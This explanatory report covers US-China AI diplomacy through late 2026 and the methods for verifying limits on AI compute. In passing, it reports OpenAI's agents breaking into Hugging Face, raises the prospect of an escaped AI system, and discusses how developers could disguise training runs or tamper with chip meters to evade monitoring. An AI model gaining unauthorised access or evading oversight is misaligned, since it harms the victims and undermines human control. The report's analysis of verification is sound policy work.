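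The table adds declarations, satellites and on-site inspections, which other proposals also include.

| Method | What it can show | Could states use it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations and audits of computing centres | How many chips a customer used and for how long | Yes, where the operator is honest |
| Satellites | Large data centres that nobody has declared | Yes, for big sites |
| On-site inspections | Whether the declared chips are there and whether they are running | Yes, if governments allow them |
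| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Secret projects and false declarations | Yes, but nobody knows how reliably |
| Devices attached to chips or data centres | Whether the activity matches the declaration | Mostly at the research stage |
| Measurement inside the chip | How much computing the chip has done | Not yet |

**Declarations and audits.** Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses, how long they use them and how much power the chips draw, for billing. An auditor could compare those records with what a developer has declared. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites software that used such data to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy. But that result came from cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested the software against a developer trying to disguise training. The records also don't cover computers that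 a developer owns and runs itself.

The European Union places extra duties on developers whose models needed more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, but it relies on the developers to report the figure. Ansari found no independent technical check of such figures in the EU, the United States or Britain.

A meter inside each chip could count the chip's calculations and report the total without revealing their purpose. Nvidia's H100 chips already have counters that track calculations, but engineers designed them to find faults, and a determined government could probably tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, and another four years to get them into enough computers. If work began at the end of 2026, the meters would not be in wide use before 2032.

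Ansari reviewed 20 hardware methods, and the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. He thinks they don't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. The IAEA's seals on nuclear containers work the same way, since they don't stop anyone from opening a container but do show when someone has.

Devices outside the chip could be ready sooner because engineers could add some of them to existing data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of everything that passes between a data centre and the outside world. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a piece of data. It changes if the data changes, but nobody can reconstruct the data from it. If an inspector later had doubts, the owner would have to show that its declared work matched the recorded fingerprints. This method comes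 close to Daley's filterability because the inspector's records would not contain the model itself.

Researchers are also trying to work out what a chip is doing from the electric current it draws. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements on an Nvidia H200. But an agreement would have to cover many thousands of chips of several types, some belonging to governments with good engineers and strong reasons to fool the sensors.

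Inspectors can count chips and check serial numbers without new technology. They can also tell whether a chip is switched on, but they can't tell what it is calculating by looking at it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) regards a complete shutdown as the most reliable fallback when other checks leave doubt, because an operator can cut the power to a whole site from one point. A pause is therefore easier to verify than a rule about which models a company may train, although it costs the owner far more. It also exposes fewer secrets, since an idle computer reveals little about its owner's methods.

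Governments could reduce the security risk of inspections by choosing carefully where to build AI data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends putting them well away from sensitive military sites and other data centres, so that inspectors see less by accident. This is much easier to do before construction, which is one of the better arguments for preparing early, even without an agreement.

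Finding hidden computers is probably the hardest part. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI tracked large sites through public documents and satellite images, but the sites it located hold only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands, and perhaps millions, have no known owner.

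Tracking new chips is more promising, because one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced chipmaking machines and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search only for those sold earlier. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first check to fail as the computing power needed for dangerous AI falls.

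Whistleblowers may reveal secret projects that satellites miss. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that a data centre needs researchers, operators, cooling technicians and suppliers, any of whom might report it. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it is 87% if 200 people know, but only 18% if 20 do. So whistleblowers, like satellites, are less useful against small projects.

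Whistleblowers are also likely to be less effective in some countries than in others. An engineer in California can speak to a journalist or a lawyer, while an engineer in China risks much more by telling a foreign government about a secret project. American negotiators might therefore doubt that whistleblowers would protect the United States as well as they protected China.

Even so, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects interviews and whistleblowers to be critical if governments need to verify an agreement soon, because neither requires new technology. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI with confidence, but that someone could probably get around the methods based on chips and devices until research has made substantial progress. For now, states could check declared sites fairly well with inspectors and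 records, but they would have a real chance of missing a hidden one. How much that matters depends on how far ahead a hidden site could put its owner.

### Talking without passing on technology

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (January 2025) proposes a more cautious start, in which the two countries avoid technical cooperation and instead discuss how to manage AI. Suitable topics include incident reporting, risk management, which AI abilities should count as red lines, and how to run a safety institute.

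The United States might also learn from China, whose three AI regulations at the time all required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still debating how to design such a system. China had no single national AI safety institute, but several Chinese organisations did similar work and could take part.

RAND's main argument is that later cooperation may depend on relationships that experts build now, as it did with nuclear safety. This is plausible, but those relationships would help only if the experts stay in their jobs and their governments consult them.

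It warns about technical cooperation because safety methods often make AI more useful too. Training a model on human ratings of its answers can teach it to refuse dangerous requests, but can also teach it to repeat Communist Party ideology. A test of hacking skills can help a developer teach a model to hack. Research into how models work internally, which is meant to show whether they are safe, has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which would be especially useful to Chinese developers because they have limited access to advanced American chips.

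Critics of engagement can object even to exchanges that seem harmless, because safety improvements may encourage people to take more risks. RAND compares this effect, called risk compensation, to drivers going faster because they have seatbelts and brakes. American officials feared, for example, that better locks on Pakistan's nuclear weapons would lead it to keep them at higher readiness. A Chinese army that considered its AI dependable might likewise use it in more dangerous roles. RAND accepts that discussing some non-technical topics could have this effect too.

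There is good reason to keep unpublished training methods out of the discussions, even if Chinese researchers will discover them anyway, as is often argued. RAND argues that even a few months' lead could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. Chinese models are about seven months behind, so a technique that saved a Chinese laboratory one month would remove a seventh of the lead. This concern barely applies to sharing a common definition of an incident, which would save a laboratory almost no time.

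Refusing official talks also does little to stop knowledge from spreading. Bucknall and colleagues note that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, including on AI safety. Much of what American officials might withhold in a meeting is already in papers that Chinese developers can read.

The proposals differ most over verification. RAND would avoid technical matters, while Bucknall and colleagues rate research on verification among the easier subjects for rivals to share. RAND's list is probably enough if the two governments want only to avoid misunderstandings. But if they may one day want limits, they will need monitoring equipment that both trust, and each will be suspicious of equipment that the other designed alone. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cautions that research on verification could also help people evade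 it.

Daley recommends testing monitoring methods jointly before governments settle their negotiating positions. An international group of scientists spent two decades doing this for nuclear tests, and the monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later drew on their work. The Joint Verification Experiment moved much faster once the American and Soviet governments wanted a result. An AI version could start with a small computer cluster running a model that anyone can download. Engineers from each country could try to hide a training run from the sensors while engineers from the other tried to detect it, without putting either country's best models at risk.

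## What have the United States and China agreed on AI so far?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed that people should control the use of nuclear weapons, begun an official dialogue on AI, and promised to set up an incident channel. According to the American side, they had also agreed to keep people involved in major military action. The two countries have not agreed to limit any AI model or to inspect each other's data centres.

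### From Woodside to Lima

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, in November 2023 and agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. They also agreed to restore high-level military contacts. China had cut several of these in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan.

The United States and China held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a report from Sandia, an American national laboratory, calls the results modest. The delegations were badly matched. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while the Chinese team included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

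The governments also wanted different things from the meeting. Washington treated it as a specialised discussion of AI risks and national security, while Beijing saw it more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Afterwards, the Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American technology restrictions. An unsigned blog, AI Prompt Packs (2026), adds that Chinese officials dismissed American worries as theoretical, but it is a weak source for what happened in a closed meeting.

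That August, a Chinese statement on talks between Foreign Minister Wang Yi and Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, indicated that there would be a second round of the AI dialogue, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024). That round did not take place while Biden was in office.

Biden and Xi made a more specific agreement in Lima in November 2024, affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was narrower than keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which is how AI Prompt Packs describes it. A government could use AI to interpret radar signals or recommend targets and still comply, as long as a person gave the order. A president with ten minutes to judge an AI system's warning of incoming missiles would control the decision but depend heavily on the system.

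### Why the talks resumed

Official talks lapsed for more than two years. Interest revived in spring 2026 because of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. The US Treasury began working with the 11 largest American banks to fix weaknesses in their software. In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. President Trump visited Xi in Beijing that month, and Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the leaders had agreed to set up a dialogue between their governments, according to Dawat Media 24's *Beijing calls for deeper US–China cooperation on AI governance*.

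Bessent also said he did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead. He expected the United States to write its own best practices and values into rules for AI and spread them to the world. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the Americans wanted to talk to protect their lead.

Each government also had complaints about the other's AI. The Next Web, citing Nikkei, reported that Washington planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China. Chinese officials doubted that the United States regulated its most advanced models well enough, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters in an article carried by ThePrint. Their doubt was reasonable, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July.

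Few people expected much from the first meeting, which took place in September during trade negotiations in New York. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, had thought the two sides might agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism.

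### Two versions of the September agreement

Trump and Xi endorsed the dialogue in Washington a few days later, and each government published its own list of results. The White House's list is *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The list from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs is *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), summarised in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026).

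| | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next talks | "By November 2026" | In November |
| Incident channel | The two countries agreed to establish one | The two countries will set one up |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | "Artificial intelligence" throughout |

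The two versions match on everything practical and differ most over what to call the technology. Trump prefers "superintelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, and he wrote that Xi seemed to like the new term. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects" the American wording, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*, and did not adopt it. This small difference shows how each government can describe the same conversation differently when there is no joint text.

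The governments disagree more seriously about where the dialogue should lead. Wang said in October that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). His ministry also wants the United Nations to have a central role. Bessent has suggested narrower topics, such as uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

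Trump wanted even less. Before the summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Afterwards, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and was at least a year ahead. "I'm not looking to open it up," he added, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. This position allows for warnings about accidents, but not for the joint technical work that would probably be needed to monitor a limit on AI.

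### Testing methods and military decisions

Bessent described the dialogue in more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which summarises the text the Treasury released, he listed three things:

- exchanging best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release
- exchanging best practices for keeping human judgement in command of the technology
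- setting up a direct channel so that either country can promptly warn the other of a serious incident involving its models

The United States and China had agreed only on the channel. Bessent said the two sides "expect" to exchange testing methods, as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), the Chinese state news agency's report on the speech, mentions the dialogue but not the testing methods or the channel.

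The United States and China could easily start exchanging testing methods, because the United States and its allies have already published advice on running automated tests. Giving China this public advice would reveal nothing new about American models, but it would also be weak evidence of American goodwill. The exchange would be stronger evidence of goodwill if each side explained how it tests for dangerous abilities and what result would lead it to delay a release.

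Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and later that neither country should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

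These are very different rules. A drone that picks its own target after losing contact with its pilot would break the first but probably not the second. The second is vague, because one officer approving a list of a thousand targets would count as human involvement. Under the second rule, both armies could probably keep every system they are known to have.

The Chinese account does not confirm either version. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", a general principle that does not mention armies. A Bulgarian report, 24 Chasa's *Доналд Тръмп*, says that Trump proposed wider cooperation on AI, but it does not mention military decisions either. The leaders may well have said what Bessent described,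 but neither government could hold the other to his account in an interview.

### Did the November talks take place?

Both governments had promised another round of the dialogue by the end of November. That round was still pending two days before the leaders met, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The reports of the Shenzhen summit describe the leaders discussing AI but mention no separate meeting of officials.

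The governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised round. The Korea Times had suggested in September that the American announcement referred to the Shenzhen summit. But Trump and Xi met for about an hour and also discussed trade, Taiwan and Iran, which left little time to compare ways of testing AI models.

The two governments brought the Board of Trade into operation in September. It held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and China's commerce ministry announced the meeting six days later, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If AI officials had also met, both governments would have had good reason to say so. The AI round therefore remains unconfirmed and may not have happened.

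### What an incident channel needs

Governments can set up a telephone line quickly, but the people at each end need information to share and rules for sharing it. Triolo told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that both countries would first need domestic systems that require AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents to share, and probably assign technical staff. He thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

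| What the channel needs | Why | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic reporting duties | A government can't pass on an incident it has not heard about | Chinese rules require some reporting; Trump's AI task force said in October that US developers must report security incidents |
| An agreed threshold | Otherwise one side's silence may look like concealment to the other | Nothing public |
| Named staff | Someone has to answer at night and understand the message | Nothing public |
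| Protection of what is sent | A warning can reveal a model's abilities or a victim's weaknesses | Nothing public |

The threshold for a warning will be hard to agree on. Triolo expects it to cover an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to a website in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings, an American think tank, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, the threshold Triolo expects would have required a warning, but the one Chan expects might not have.

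A low threshold for using the channel would give the two governments regular practice, but each would also learn how the other's models fail. A high threshold would protect secrets, but officials might go years without using the channel and have no experience handling a real message when the first one arrived.

A warning can prevent a misunderstanding only if the AI company notices the problem quickly and tells its government at once. OpenAI took a week to recognise its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack. Had the victim been Chinese, it could have traced the attack to American computers in that time and decided that it was deliberate. Distrustful powers could easily misread such an incident as intentional escalation, according to a text published by Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing.

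The receiving government would also have to believe the warning. A state that had deliberately attacked a power grid could use the channel to blame an escaped AI system. Records of what the system did would help show whether the claim was true, but its owner would want to keep them secret. The two governments could agree beforehand on a short list of facts to send, such as when the system started, which networks it reached and when its owner shut it down.

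Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly, so it would need a different route from a report about a hacked website. Neither government has said publicly what should happen after an alert. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) warns that an endorsement by leaders "produces a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise action.

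### Would anyone answer?

American officials have tried to reach China in emergencies and gotten no reply. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, which made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. The American embassy spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who would talk. In August 2022, during the crisis over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, Chinese commanders did not return calls from senior Pentagon officials. In February 2023, China refused a call about the Chinese balloon. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Biden's policy on Asia, said in 2021 that when the United States had used hotlines with China, they had rung for hours in an empty room.

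The equipment worked on these occasions. Chinese commanders may have lacked permission to talk until political leaders had settled on a position, or they may have stayed silent in protest. Better equipment would not fix either problem. The two militaries at least acknowledged the problem in September, when, according to Xinhua, they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

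The AI channel may do better because it grew out of trade talks. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice Premier He Lifeng, have dealt with each other regularly, and their officials have kept talking through disputes over tariffs. But finance and trade officials know little about AI models, and the armed forces would still have to handle an incident involving weapons. The channel could also close if the trade talks collapse.

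### Talking while tightening chip controls

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres in other countries. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the new rule requires exporters to get a licence to send these chips to five countries, including Singapore, Malaysia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures.

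The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to Mint. So the department Bessent leads helped cut off the chips China needs for AI, and it is also building a dialogue with China on AI safety. He sees no contradiction, and said the understanding on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition".

One reading is that rivals can cooperate on shared dangers while competing over everything else. After the chip rule, Xi still met Trump, repeated his support for keeping AI under human control, and said the two countries should constructively manage disagreements they could not yet resolve. In July 2024, by contrast, China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Its decision to keep talking about AI is therefore some evidence that it values the dialogue.

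Another interpretation is that the talks demand little of either government and change nothing. Neither government has delayed a model, admitted an inspector or, as far as is publicly known, sent a warning. China also wanted to stay friendly in November to prevent further export controls and keep a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who calls Trump the "best option" for Xi. On this view, Beijing was protecting its relationship with Trump, and AI safety was an uncontroversial subject for a communiqué.

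The second reading fits the evidence better so far. A government that planned to race would have signed everything the two have signed, so their agreements are weak evidence of what either would do under pressure. The talks could still be useful even if they reveal nothing about intentions, because a warning that keeps an accident from being mistaken for an attack would greatly benefit both countries. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow, though he accepts that dialogue could serve as a confidence-building measure.

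An embarrassing warning would be better evidence, as would talks that continued after China had carried out its threatened countermeasures. The chip rule also makes trust harder to build, because every new restriction reminds Chinese officials that the United States means to keep China behind.

### Have the scientists helped?

Researchers and former officials from the two countries kept meeting while their governments were not talking about AI. Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. A participant named Edelman says in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that the dialogue takes place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". He describes political relations between the governments as a constant obstacle, even for academics.

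The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023, bring together prominent scientists from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants proposed a rule against AI systems improving themselves without approval, along with other red lines.

It is hard to show that either dialogue changed official policy. Xi's statement that AI must always remain under human control resembles the scientists' position, but the Chinese government had already used the phrase in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. In 2022, the United States had committed to human control of nuclear decisions, and it was urging China to do the same before the Lima summit. None of the texts from 2026 includes the scientists' more demanding rule about self-improvement.

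The official talks cover some of the same subjects that academics had been raising. The text from Tsinghua's centre discusses cyber incidents and biological risks, and Bessent proposed similar topics in September. But by then Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face had given officials their own reasons to worry about cyber incidents, and biological weapons were already a familiar concern to both governments.

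The unofficial meetings have probably helped more by keeping people in contact. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, argued for practical cooperation alongside competition in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), a few weeks before the September talks. People like her can explain to their own governments what worries the other side, but governments don't always use them. American technical experts in Geneva faced diplomats only two months after Chinese scientists had discussed red lines with Western colleagues in Beijing.
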